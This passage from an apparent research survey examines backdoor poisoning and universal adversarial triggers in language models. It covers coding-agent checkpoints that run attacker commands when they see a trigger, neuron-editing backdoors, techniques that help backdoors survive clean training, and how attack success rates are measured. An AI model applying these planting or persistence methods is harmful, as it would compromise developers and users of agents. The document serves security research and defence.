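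The 92% is probably the share of triggered prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 samples, not the share of single runs that would go wrong. This scoring rule comes only from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), as the paper's abstract doesn't give one. If the report is right, the average chance of the command in a single run could be as low as about 8%, because 1 − (1 − 0.08)³² ≈ 0.93, or far higher if most prompts set off the backdoor nearly every time. Either way, the risk is serious for an agent that runs thousands of times a day, but the 92% is not comparable with an attack success rate based on one attempt per input.

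According to the same report, the poisoned documents resembled ordinary developer material, such as the notes that programmers attach to code changes. The trigger was the string "anthropic" in a file path, and the command would download and run a remote script. In the tests, ordinary requests never activated the backdoor.

### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents

Many developers download a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's parameters, instead of pre-training their own model. They sometimes also download a dataset to fine-tune the checkpoint on. In *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that either download can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), a team that includes three of the post's contributors, built checkpoints that do this from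 Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters.

A coding agent works through a harness, a program that runs the model's commands and shows it files and command results. In Syros and colleagues' attack, the trigger is a string that appears in one of those results, for instance when the agent opens a file that contains it. The user never types the trigger and may never see it. The model then issues a command that deletes the working files, leaks everything typed in the terminal, or lets the attacker connect to the machine.

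They planted the backdoor by training the model on about 2,400 solved coding tasks, plus poisoned copies equal to 25% or 50% of that number. Each poisoned copy had a clean twin with the same content but no trigger, followed by the normal next step. Without the twins, the model might learn to issue the command after any similar file, rather than only when the trigger is present.

On tasks like those used in training, the backdoor worked 86% to 100% of the time at both poisoning levels. In five GitHub repositories that the model had not trained on, the average ASR was 33% to 63% at the lower level, depending on the model and the command, and 84% to 95% at the higher level. Poisoned examples made up a far larger share of the data than in the work of Souly and colleagues, although their number (roughly 600 or 1,200) was only about two to five times the 250 documents used there. An attacker who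 builds the checkpoint controls all of the training data, so they don't need to keep the poisoned share small.

Syros and colleagues' models also had to write out reasoning about the trigger. The poisoned examples included lines stating that the model has seen the trigger and will issue the command. When the researchers left these lines out, the ASR on unfamiliar repositories fell to 1% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger one. Anyone who reads the model's reasoning can therefore spot this backdoor. However, the larger model still reached 61% on familiar tasks without the lines, which suggests that bigger models might not need them.

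Planting the backdoor made the models worse at coding. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1%. The attackers then briefly trained it with reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks, which raised the score to 40.9% and lifted its score on a second benchmark above the original model's. The attack success rate hardly changed, going from 94.8% to 96.2%. The 9-billion-parameter model recovered less, scoring 47.3% on SWE-bench Verified after the same training, compared with 54.3% before the attack, partly because it ran out of time more often. Syros and colleagues say that victims may adopt a backdoored model because it outperforms the clean one. Their results support this only for the smaller model on the second benchmark, and the clean model did not get the extra training.

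### Other routes, and the access each one needs

An attacker who can change a model's parameters may not need poisoned data. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes Lazarus, a method that plants a backdoor by rewriting fewer than ten neurons. A neuron here is a small unit that computes a number from the text so far and makes certain next tokens more likely in proportion to that number. Some neurons are dormant, meaning the model behaves almost the same without them. The attacker rewrites one dormant neuron for each token of a short command.

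Each neuron has a gate that applies the function silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) to a score z. At z = −6 the gate's output is about −0.01, so the neuron does almost nothing, and at z = 6 it is about 5.99. The attacker sets the neuron's weights so that z is strongly negative on ordinary text and positive when the trigger is present and the neuron's token should come next. This builds in both halves of the backdoor objective by hand, and the attacker can then adjust the edited weights for a few hundred steps.

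Zeng and colleagues edited seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B using 23 example sessions. The model issued the command in 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in none of the ordinary ones. The larger Qwen3.6-27B was harder to control, with an attack success rate of 51% after 23 examples and 84% after about 2,400. The attacker needs write access to the model's parameters, which an insider or someone who shares modified models online might have. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds compromised accounts and storage systems as possible routes. Microsoft had not seen real attackers use the technique when Pogorelec wrote in November 2026.

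An attacker can also plant a trigger through the training code. Li and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which the attacker alters only the code that computes the loss, and the developer trains the model on their own clean data. This works only if nobody notices the change in the code. Developers of agents often record an agent at work and train on the recordings. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with the websites or tools the agent uses during the recording.

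| Route | Access the attacker needs | Studied by |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | A way to publish text that the developer will collect | Souly and colleagues; Hu and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning data | A way to add examples, and often their labels | Li and colleagues |
| Human feedback | A job as an annotator, or control of one's account | Rando and Tramèr |
| The agent's environment | Control of content the agent meets while the developer records it | *Malice in Agentland* |
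| Released weights | Write access to the parameters, and a victim who uses the result | Syros and colleagues; Zeng and colleagues |
| Training code | A change to code that the developer runs without noticing | Earlier work cited by Li and colleagues |

### Do planted triggers survive later clean training?

A developer who starts from someone else's model will usually train it further. In most experiments, this training weakens a backdoor without removing it.

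Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, followed a backdoor through the two stages that developers commonly use to make a coding agent. The trigger was a comment in the code that made the agent upload a file of passwords and keys. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% at the start. The developer, unaware of the backdoor, then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 clean examples and applied reinforcement learning.

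| Qwen model | ASR after clean fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning | The same two figures if the attacker prepared the backdoor to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% | 21%, 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 74%, 76% |
| 30 billion parameters | 7% | 8% | 37%, 36% |

Fine-tuning did nearly all of the damage to the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the remainder alone. Zhan and colleagues explain the first effect by looking at a single step of clean training, which moves θ a small distance η against the gradient of the clean loss. To first order, the loss on triggered examples changes like this:

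new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (g_backdoor · g_clean)

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, so the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor gets weaker. If they are unrelated, the product is about zero and the backdoor stays as it was, as in the toy classifier, where clean reviews do not affect b. An attacker can therefore make a backdoor last by starting with a very low backdoor loss and adjusting the model so that the two gradients conflict less. Zhan and colleagues did both before releasing the model, using their own clean examples because they assumed the attacker could not see the developer's.

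The preparation worked best on the 7-billion-parameter model. The results for the largest model are harder to interpret because planting the backdoor badly damaged it. Before the developer had done anything, the backdoored version solved 6.7% of the benchmark's software problems, compared with 33.7% for the clean version. A developer who ran that benchmark would have rejected the model, so the attack failed on the first half of the objective.

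Backdoors planted during pre-training have to survive more training than those planted later. Souly and colleagues kept training their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that varied with how they had spread the poison through the data, but with no clear pattern. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents survived a complete round of clean post-training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested several behaviours with 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned, and all except jailbreaking persisted through post-training.

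The exception makes sense in terms of gradients. Safety training contains many harmful requests followed by refusals, which is the opposite of what a jailbreak backdoor teaches, whereas ordinary training contains little that would counteract a backdoor that produces gibberish after a rare string. Still, safety training does not reliably remove harmful backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic planted triggers that made models write insecure code, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that a range of safety-training methods failed to remove them.

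The length of the trigger also affects whether a backdoor survives further training. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo in which backdoors with short triggers almost stopped working after one round of renewed safety training, while those with long triggers kept a high attack success rate (ASR) through several rounds. The suggested reason is that a short trigger barely changes how the model represents a harmful request, so safety training on requests without the trigger also changes how the model responds when the trigger is present. Long triggers are easier for a person to notice, so an attacker may have to give up some durability to avoid detection.

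Fine-tuning a model on an unrelated task does not reliably remove a backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) planted one that makes a model reveal its confidential instructions when the input reaches a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned on news classification, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time, and the model classified news about as accurately as one without the backdoor (91.6% against 91.7%).

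In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoored agents to learn a second backdoor whose trigger the defender knew. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors, even though the defender did not know their triggers. In some of the other cases, the original trigger still worked but set off the new backdoor's action. When the researchers then trained the agents to ignore the second trigger, nearly all of the remaining original backdoors stopped working too, though the researchers still found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a model they examined.

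## How is each attack measured, and what do the numbers show on the same model?

Many of the results above are hard to compare because researchers usually report a universal attack as a drop in accuracy and a backdoor attack as a success rate. But both figures come from the same counts, so a reader can often convert one into the other.

### The four measures

Suppose a researcher has a set of test inputs and knows the correct label y of each input x. A classifier gives x the label f(x; θ), and the attacker wants it to give the label ỹ.

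- clean accuracy = the share of all test inputs for which f(x; θ) = y
- clean-accuracy drop = clean accuracy of the clean model − clean accuracy of the backdoored model
- accuracy under trigger = the share of all test inputs for which f(t ⊕ x; θ) = y
- attack success rate (ASR) = the share of eligible inputs for which f(t ⊕ x; θ) = ỹ

If the attacker only wants a wrong answer and doesn't mind which, any label other than y counts as a success.

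Researchers differ over which inputs they count when measuring an attack's success. *BITE* (2022), which describes a backdoor attack on text classifiers, counts only inputs whose true label is not the attacker's target. For the universal attack in *LinkPrompt* (2024), Xu and Wang count only inputs that the model classifies correctly without the trigger. Li and colleagues divide the number of successes by the number of attempts, a definition that does not specify which inputs count as attempts.

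### A worked example

Suppose a test set contains 500 negative and 500 positive film reviews, and a classifier labels 450 of each correctly. An attacker then adds a trigger to all 1,000 reviews to make the classifier label them "positive".

| Reviews | Labelled negative | Labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| 500 negative, no trigger | 450 | 50 |
| 500 positive, no trigger | 50 | 450 |
| 500 negative, with trigger | 20 | 480 |
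| 500 positive, with trigger | 0 | 500 |

These counts give five different figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | (450 + 450) / 1,000 | 90% |
| ASR over all negative reviews | 480 / 500 | 96% |
| ASR over negative reviews first classified correctly | (480 − 50) / 450 | 95.6% |
| "ASR" over all reviews (wrong) | (480 + 500) / 1,000 | 98% |
| Accuracy under trigger | (20 + 500) / 1,000 | 52% |

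The 95.6% leaves out the 50 negative reviews that the classifier labeled positive even without the trigger, and still labels positive when the attacker adds it. Both this figure and the 96% are reasonable, and they are close because the classifier is fairly accurate.

The 98% is a mistake because it counts positive reviews that get a positive label, and the attacker gains nothing from those. On a test set with 900 positive and 100 negative reviews, a trigger with no effect would score 82% by this measure, because the classifier would label 810 positive reviews and 10 negative ones "positive".

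The 52% accuracy under trigger makes a nearly perfect attack look mediocre. The trigger can't cause errors on positive reviews (it even corrects 50 earlier ones), so a perfect attack would still leave accuracy at 50%. Reporting accuracy separately for each class avoids this problem. On negative reviews, accuracy under trigger is 4%, so the ASR is 100% minus 4%, or 96%. Likewise, the five-token trigger in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, which left a classifier with 2.4% accuracy on positive reviews, had an ASR of 97.6%. This conversion works only when a task has two labels. SNLI has three, so a trigger that sharply lowers accuracy on entailment pairs may make the model label some of them "neutral" and others "contradiction".

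The 96% includes 50 reviews that the classifier would have got wrong without any trigger. Such errors matter little when an attack nearly always works, but they can account for most of a low ASR. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) tested ten backdoor attacks on sentiment classifiers at a poisoning rate of 1%. In the harder version, where the attacker could not change any labels, the RIPPLES attack had an ASR of 14.5% on a BERT classifier whose clean accuracy was 90.1%. That classifier misclassified about 10% of ordinary reviews, so the trigger may have had almost no effect.

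### Two models, with and without the trigger

To find out what a trigger does and where its effect comes from, a researcher can test a clean model and a backdoored one, each with and without the trigger. This gives four cells:

| | Input without the trigger | Input with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | Normal performance | Effect of the trigger on a model that nobody tampered with |
| Backdoored model | Damage to normal performance, and how often the attacker's output appears by accident | Effect of the planted trigger |

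Only the top row applies to a universal attack on a clean model. The attacker doesn't change the model's parameters, so there is no drop in clean accuracy to measure.

In papers on universal attacks, "accuracy drop" means the difference between a model's accuracy on clean inputs and the same model's accuracy on inputs with the trigger. The attacker wants this drop to be large. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports drops of 14% to 51% for triggers found on an older kind of classifier and then tested on a BERT-based one, whose clean accuracy was about 92%. The clean-accuracy drop in papers on backdoors compares two models on inputs without a trigger, and a backdoor attacker wants it to be close to zero.

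Showing that someone has planted a backdoor requires all four cells. Comparing the two cells without a trigger shows whether the backdoored model still works normally. The backdoored model's response to the trigger shows whether the attack works, and the clean model's response to the same trigger shows whether the tampering was responsible. If the trigger in the worked example also made a clean classifier label 450 of the 500 negative reviews positive, the backdoor would explain only 6 of the 96 percentage points.

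*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) turns this comparison into a measure, the attack success rate difference:

ASRD = | ASR of the backdoored model − ASR of the clean model |

with the same triggered test inputs for both models. The paper applied it to two backdoor attacks designed to escape notice, SynAtk and StyAtk, and concluded that the trigger did not cause most of the misclassifications. Measured by ASRD, SynAtk was much the stronger of the two. (The absolute value is an odd choice, because a trigger that worked better on the clean model would also get a positive score.)

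Hu and colleagues reported results for all four cells for the coding agents described in the previous section. They gave the triggered prompts to models trained without poison, which never issued the attacker's command. They also gave the poisoned models ordinary requests, and test prompts with a neutral identifier in place of the trigger. The command appeared in none of the responses to the ordinary requests and in at most 0.06% of responses to the altered test prompts. The neutral identifier is a control that tests whether the model reacts to the trigger itself or to the kind of text around it.

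Lyu planted triggers in four models that predict from clinical notes whether a patient will die in hospital. The results table compares the clean and backdoored models on ordinary notes and gives the backdoored models' ASR on triggered notes, which is 88% to 91%. The problem is that it leaves out the clean models' response to the trigger. For ordinary notes, the table uses AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Accuracy would be misleading because 88% of the hospital stays in the test set ended in survival, so a model that always predicted survival would be 88% accurate.

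In one experiment, the trigger was meant to make the model predict survival for patients who died. The ASR was 90.3% and the clean accuracy was 89.5%. The test set contained 3,107 stays, 359 of which ended in death, so the model made about 326 errors without the trigger. If nearly all of those errors were missed deaths, the model already predicted survival for about 90% of the patients who died. These figures can't rule this out, though the model may have done much better. The reverse attack, which made the model predict death for survivors, had the same ASR and a clean accuracy of 89.1%. This result is far more convincing because the model could have wrongly predicted death for at most 12% of the 2,748 survivors without the trigger.

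### Both attacks on RoBERTa-large

In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran a backdoor attack and a universal attack on RoBERTa-large, a pre-trained model closely related to BERT. The model is now mainly of historical interest, but they ran the same tests on both kinds of trigger.

During pre-training, RoBERTa-large learned to fill in blanks in text. A developer can use this to build a classifier from very few labelled examples. To classify film reviews, the developer adds a template such as "It was ___." to each review and fine-tunes the model to fill the blank with "good" or "bad". Xu and colleagues built classifiers this way for six datasets: fake reviews, fake news, hate speech, two sets of film reviews (IMDB and SST) and news articles sorted by topic (AG). They used 64 training examples per class for fake reviews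 and fake news, and 16 for the others.

Both attackers had access to the pre-trained model and a collection of ordinary text, but they didn't know which task the developer would choose and couldn't see the finished classifier.

#### How they planted triggers

A backdoor attacker who doesn't know the task can't choose a target label. Xu and colleagues instead tied each trigger to a fixed vector, a list of 1,024 numbers. They chose six rare tokens, including "cf" and "mn", and continued RoBERTa-large's training on 30,000 sentences with the loss

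L = L_P + average over triggers i and sentences x of ‖ h(x, tᵢ) − vᵢ ‖

where L_P is the ordinary pre-training loss, h(x, tᵢ) is the vector that the model computes for the blank when sentence x contains trigger tᵢ, vᵢ is the fixed vector for that trigger, and ‖ ‖ measures the distance between the two. This has the same two parts as the backdoor loss in the first section, with a vector in place of a label.

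When the developer fine-tunes the model, it learns to turn the vector at the blank into a label. Each vᵢ therefore ends up producing a label, but the attacker can't tell in advance which one. To cover as many labels as possible, Xu and colleagues chose three pairs of opposite vectors, with each pair at right angles to the other two. If one vector leads to "good", its opposite will probably lead to "bad".

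#### How they found triggers

For the universal attack, Xu and colleagues left the model alone and looked for text that stops it from filling in blanks correctly:

t̂ = argmin over t of the average over x of log p(correct word | x, t)

Xu and colleagues expected a trigger that confuses the pre-trained model to also confuse classifiers built from it. They searched for triggers with a version of Wallace and colleagues' beam search, using 512 examples for each trigger, and found phrases such as "Videos Loading Replay" and "Email Cancel Send". They think these phrases come from poorly cleaned web pages in the pre-training data, from which the model learned misleading associations with leftover menu and button text.

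The triggers were three or five tokens long, some designed for general use and others for a particular position relative to the blank. Triggers made of random words served as a baseline.

#### Results

Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if at least one trigger in a set makes the classifier mislabel an input it had classified correctly. The table gives percentages averaged over four templates, with the spread between templates after the ± sign. The found triggers in the table are the five-token ones made for a particular position, which did best on average.

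| Dataset | Clean accuracy, clean model | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | ASR, planted triggers | ASR, found triggers | ASR, random five-word triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 85.9 | 83.8 | 99.7 ± 0.3 | 36.0 ± 21.2 | 17.7 ± 13.9 |
| Fake news | 76.8 | 75.2 | 99.8 ± 0.2 | 61.8 ± 23.9 | 12.8 ± 7.9 |
| Hate speech | 81.8 | 79.3 | 99.6 ± 0.7 | 51.1 ± 17.4 | 29.2 ± 16.9 |
| IMDB | 85.7 | 84.4 | 98.1 ± 3.1 | 43.7 ± 7.4 | 8.1 ± 5.4 |
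| SST | 85.5 | 88.9 | 99.9 ± 0.0 | 62.6 ± 21.6 | 33.0 ± 21.0 |
| AG | 87.1 | 86.0 | 100 ± 0.0 | 43.9 ± 38.3 | 5.6 ± 4.5 |

On average, the planted triggers succeeded on 99.5% of inputs, the found triggers on 49.9% and the random ones on about 18%. Planting the triggers lowered average clean accuracy from 83.8% to 82.9%. On SST the backdoored model did better than the clean one, probably by chance.

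Random triggers are the baseline for judging the triggers found by search. On SST, random words already flipped a third of the correct answers, so the search raised that share by only about 30 percentage points, compared with 49 on fake news.

The found triggers were also much less reliable. Two of the four templates add only a blank, and the other two add a blank and a few words, as in "It was ___." Averaged over both kinds of five-token found trigger, the ASR was about 65% with the blank-only templates and 33% with the worded ones. The gap was wider on AG, at 60.5% against 7.6%. A universal attack's success therefore depends on which template the developer later chooses, whereas the planted triggers worked with all four. Training the classifiers on more examples, up to 128 per class, also weakened the found triggers but had little effect on the planted ones.

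Xu and colleagues then used the triggers found on RoBERTa-large to attack classifiers built from BERT-large. The five-token, position-specific triggers succeeded on about 41% of inputs on average, which is less than a fifth lower than their success rate on RoBERTa-large. The three-token ones succeeded about as often on both models.

The universal attack failed on conventionally fine-tuned classifiers. The developer of such a classifier adds a new output layer, which reads a single vector summarising the whole text rather than filling in a blank, and trains it together with the rest of the model. Xu and colleagues searched the pre-trained model for triggers that shift this vector as far as possible, but the resulting five-token triggers succeeded on only about 3% to 15% of inputs, little better than random words. Fine-tuning changes the vector so much that triggers found beforehand no longer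 have the intended effect. Wallace and colleagues did succeed with universal attacks on conventional classifiers, but they searched the finished model, which Xu and colleagues' attacker could not see.

### Is the comparison fair?

The backdoor attacker had six triggers to try on each input, while the universal attacker had three. If each found trigger had the same independent chance of success, doubling the universal attacker's tries would raise its ASR from 49.9% to 1 − (1 − 0.499)² ≈ 75%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because if three triggers fail on an input, the next three are likely to fail too. So the extra tries may explain part of the gap in ASR, but not all of it.

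Counting any success within a set also makes the planted triggers look more effective. If three of them always produce "good" and three always produce "bad", together they can flip every correct answer, for an ASR of 100%. Any one of them flips only about half, because the other half already have the label it produces, but it succeeds on every input that doesn't already have that label. A better test would use one trigger at a time and count only the inputs whose true label differs from the one it produces. Xu and colleagues report results only for whole sets.

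They also left one of the four cells empty, since they did not test "cf" and the other planted tokens on clean classifiers. As a rough comparison, even sets of three random five-word triggers flipped only 18% of correct answers, so six rare tokens would probably have flipped far fewer than 99.5%.

The planted triggers were in a modified copy of RoBERTa-large, but the trigger search used the original. Nobody searched the modified copy for triggers, so the experiment can't show whether planting a backdoor makes a model easier or harder to attack in other ways.

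A stronger search narrows the gap. Xu and Wang attacked the same model on the same six datasets, and added a second term to the loss:

L = L_adv + α L_sem

The first term is Xu and colleagues' objective, and the second favours token sequences to which the model assigns a high probability. The weight α balances the two terms. With the best α for each dataset, five-token triggers had an ASR above 70% on all six, and close to 100% on AG, SST and IMDB. Their formula also scores a single trigger rather than a set of three. These ASRs are best cases, because an attacker who doesn't know the task can't choose α to suit it.

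Xu and Wang also tried their triggers on GPT-3.5-turbo, where the ASR ranged from 24% on SST to 64% on fake news. The 64% figure overstates the triggers' effect, because the model's clean accuracy on fake news was only 55%. A model guessing at random between two labels would get about half of its originally correct answers wrong on a second attempt, even without a trigger.

The planted triggers were stronger and far more consistent than the found ones, and the extra tries probably don't explain the difference. The size of the gap, 50 points, depends on how Xu and colleagues counted successes and how hard they searched.

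### What replaces accuracy for generated text?

A chatbot's reply usually has no single correct label, so researchers need another way to decide whether an attack worked. This is easiest when the attacker wants a fixed text. *BadLingual* (2025) uses exact match, which counts a success only if the model produces the attacker's whole statement accurately. Hu and colleagues looked for a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script, allowing small variations in how the model wrote the command. They then used another language model to check whether the commands would work, and it classified 94% to 98.5% of them as working, depending on the trigger.

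#### Judged harm

For a jailbreak, the researcher has to decide whether a reply is harmful, and usually leaves this to another model, called a judge. Judges make mistakes. If a is the true success rate, s is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and e is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes, then

observed ASR = s·a + e·(1 − a)

Suppose an attack truly succeeds on 30% of requests to each of two chatbots, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes on both. If the judge wrongly counts 5% of the first chatbot's failures as successes, the observed ASR is 30.5%. If it wrongly counts 20% of the second chatbot's failures, perhaps because its answers ramble, the observed ASR is 41%. The second chatbot would look much more vulnerable, even though the attack succeeds equally often on both.

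*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues for this reason that using the same judge throughout does not make a comparison valid, whether between models or between attacks. It cites a finding that the observed ASR falls as replies get longer, which may only mean that the judge's error rate changes with length. It also cites evidence that common judges count some hallucinated replies as successes. If people check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each model and each attack, the researcher can estimate s and e and correct the result:

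a = (observed ASR − e) / (s − e)

The correction helps only if researchers have already defined what counts as harmful. The paper notes that jailbreak studies rarely define systematic criteria for success.

#### Reward scores

A researcher can also score replies with a reward model r, of the kind developers use in RLHF, provided nobody has poisoned it. The effect of a trigger is then the average fall in score:

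average over x of [ r(x, reply to x) − r(x, reply to t ⊕ x) ]

Both replies are scored against the request without the trigger, so the trigger's wording can't affect the scores. A reward score shows differences in degree that a yes-or-no verdict misses. However, an average drop of two points could mean that every reply got slightly worse or that a few became very harmful. Scores from different reward models are also not on the same scale.

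#### Any success in k attempts

Chatbots and agents often choose their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different outputs. Researchers therefore sometimes draw k outputs for each prompt and count a success if any of them shows the attacker's behaviour. If the chance of this in one attempt is pᵢ for prompt i, then

Pass@k = average over i of [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ ]

Hu and colleagues report their main success rate as Pass@32. They argue that this is the right measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

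Results with and without a trigger should also be compared over the same number of attempts. Hu and colleagues also tried a trigger made of rare punctuation marks. With it, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of prompts (Pass@32). On matching prompts without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of single samples. Over 32 attempts, that would be at most 32 × 0.06% ≈ 1.9% of prompts. The trigger still has a clear effect, but the margin is smaller than it appears when 10.5% is compared directly with 0.06%.

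### How work from 2025 and 2026 reports these measures

Recent experiments measure normal performance in different ways. Hu and colleagues tested whether their agents could write the right command for an ordinary task. After all stages of training, the largest poisoned models got the first token of the command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model, and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) uses MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which a judge grades the chatbot's answers, and found that the backdoored models scored almost the same as the clean ones. A score like this can show that a chatbot is still generally useful, but it could easily miss a backdoor that sometimes goes off by accident.

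Several papers therefore measure accidental activation separately. *BadLingual* calls the share of clean inputs that set off the backdoor the "false rejection rate", although it has nothing to do with refusals. *Under the Skin* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, reports the ASR with and without the trigger. For one of its four target behaviours, the ASR with the trigger was 100% on two small InternVL-3 models, but the models in that test also showed the behaviour on 41% to 49% of inputs without the trigger. For another target behaviour, the rate without the trigger was at most 3.5%. An ASR of 100% therefore represents a much larger effect for the second behaviour than for the first.

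A backdoor can also respond to text that only resembles its trigger. Souly and colleagues measured how often a model still behaves normally when the input contains something similar to the trigger. This near-trigger accuracy stayed high. Lyu found the opposite in other backdoored classifiers. Their sentiment accuracy was 97% without a trigger, 2% with the full trigger and 20% with only part of it, so part of the trigger was usually enough. Someone could set off such a backdoor by accident, and a defender could find it without recovering the exact trigger.

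In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, the attacker has to write a prompt that leads the model to produce the trigger in its own answer. The paper reports how often the trigger appears separately from how often the attack succeeds once it does (the ASR). The overall success rate is the product of the two, so if a prompt produced the trigger half the time and the attack then worked 90% of the time, 45% of attempts would succeed. The paper treats the ASR as the overall rate because the best prompts produce the trigger nearly every time. This is reasonable for an attacker who can use those prompts, but it overstates the success rate for one who can't.

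## Can a model that nobody poisoned contain a backdoor?

In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, planted triggers succeeded about twice as often as ones found by search. But other researchers have searched clean models and found triggers that work on about 90% of inputs. Researchers disagree about whether a model with such a trigger has a backdoor. Some say a model has a backdoor only if somebody put it there, while others count any fixed trigger that reliably changes the output, whatever its origin.

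### Defining a backdoor by its cause

In *Hidden Backdoors*, Li and colleagues class the triggers of Wallace and colleagues as universal perturbations, not backdoors, because nobody had contaminated the model. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) also separates the two, but describes a universal adversarial patch, a pattern that fools a classifier on almost any input, as to some extent a "ghost" backdoor. The patch acts much like a backdoor, but its effect comes from an intrinsic property of a clean model.

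The survey gives two differences between a patch and a planted trigger. The first is that a planted trigger is arbitrary, whereas a patch depends on the model. This matches the earlier finding that an attacker who searches a model has little control over the wording. However, this difference is in how the attacker obtained the trigger, and it may not be apparent from the trigger itself.

The second difference is that planted triggers usually succeed much more often, especially when the attacker wants one particular wrong output. Xu and colleagues' results fit this, although their universal attacker could not see the finished classifiers.

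### Defining a backdoor by behaviour

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, compare backdoors to security holes in ordinary software. A programmer can plant a hole on purpose, but many are accidents, and an intruder can use either kind. They define a backdoor vulnerability by four properties:

- Functionality: the model is accurate on ordinary inputs.
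- Exploitability: adding the trigger makes the model give the attacker's chosen label.
- Uniformity: the same trigger works on most of the inputs that the attacker wants to change.
- Human perception stability: the trigger doesn't change the label that a person would give.

Write g(x) for input x with the trigger applied, and h(x) for the label that a person would give it. The definition then requires

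average of L( f(x), y ) ≤ η

average of L( f(g(x)), ỹ ) ≤ τ

average of L( h(g(x)), h(x) ) ≤ γ

where η, τ and γ are small thresholds. The second line covers both exploitability and uniformity, because an average loss can be small only if the trigger works on most inputs. Nobody can compute h, so in practice Tao and colleagues limit the size of the change instead, for example the number of pixels or words.

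The formulas do not include the model's history. Tao and colleagues call such a vulnerability a natural backdoor if the training data was clean and nobody interfered with the training.

Tao and colleagues distinguish natural backdoors from universal adversarial perturbations, which they say have no particular target label, change only the input's raw values, and must be too faint to notice. This distinction works for the image attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues but not for text, where Wallace and colleagues chose a target label and anyone can see the added words. Tao and colleagues also cite Wallace and colleagues' search as a way to find one type of natural backdoor. In text, then, a natural backdoor is a universal adversarial trigger that works very reliably and would not change a person's answer.

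So the dispute is partly about how to define "backdoor", but the definition has practical consequences. A developer who accepts the causal definition could prove that nobody had touched the training data and declare the model free of backdoors, while users remained exposed to a trigger that works 90% of the time. That trigger would count as a backdoor under the behavioural definition, but its existence would not show that anybody had done anything wrong.

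### How common are natural backdoors?

Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 normally trained models and reported 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Forty of the models classify images, 14 classify text and two analyse computer code. The 315 backdoors span all four of the paper's classes of image backdoor, so most of them are probably in the image models.

Tao and colleagues looked for them by searching clean models for triggers of the same form as those in known backdoor attacks. They accepted a trigger only if it was no larger than the planted one it imitated. The best patch triggers had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 88% on 20 classifiers of small photographs. The search failed for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image. The average ASR there was 32%, so some planted triggers have no good natural counterpart.

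Another form of attack replaces half of the picture with half of a picture from another class. The average attack success rate was 99.95%, which Tao and colleagues find unsurprising. A person might also hesitate over a picture that is half cat and half aeroplane, so it is doubtful that these triggers meet the fourth condition.

Tao and colleagues found triggers of at most ten words with an ASR above 80% for all 14 text models, which classified film reviews or news. A one-word trigger reached 84.8% on a review classifier built on ALBERT, a relative of BERT. On another set of reviews, four words were enough to exceed 94% on classifiers built on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa.

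Their most striking example is the word "tomatoes", which turns positive verdicts on film reviews negative. They report that it flips 90% of all the test samples in two datasets. That can't be literally true, because the word can't flip reviews that the model already classifies as negative. If the 90% is a share of the positive reviews, it is the ASR. If it is the share of all reviews that the model labels negative once the trigger is present, and half of the reviews are positive, the ASR is about 80%, since (100% + 80%) / 2 = 90%. Either way, the word is very effective, even though no reader would take it as a criticism of a film.

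Another of their examples is much weaker. The trigger "compelling refreshing refreshing" makes a classifier label negative reviews positive, but these are words of praise, which a classifier is supposed to respond to. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues banned such words from their search. When Arockiaraj and colleagues reran the search without the ban, it produced "sucks lifeless lifeless" as a trigger for negative labels and "vividly thought-provoking captivating" for positive ones.

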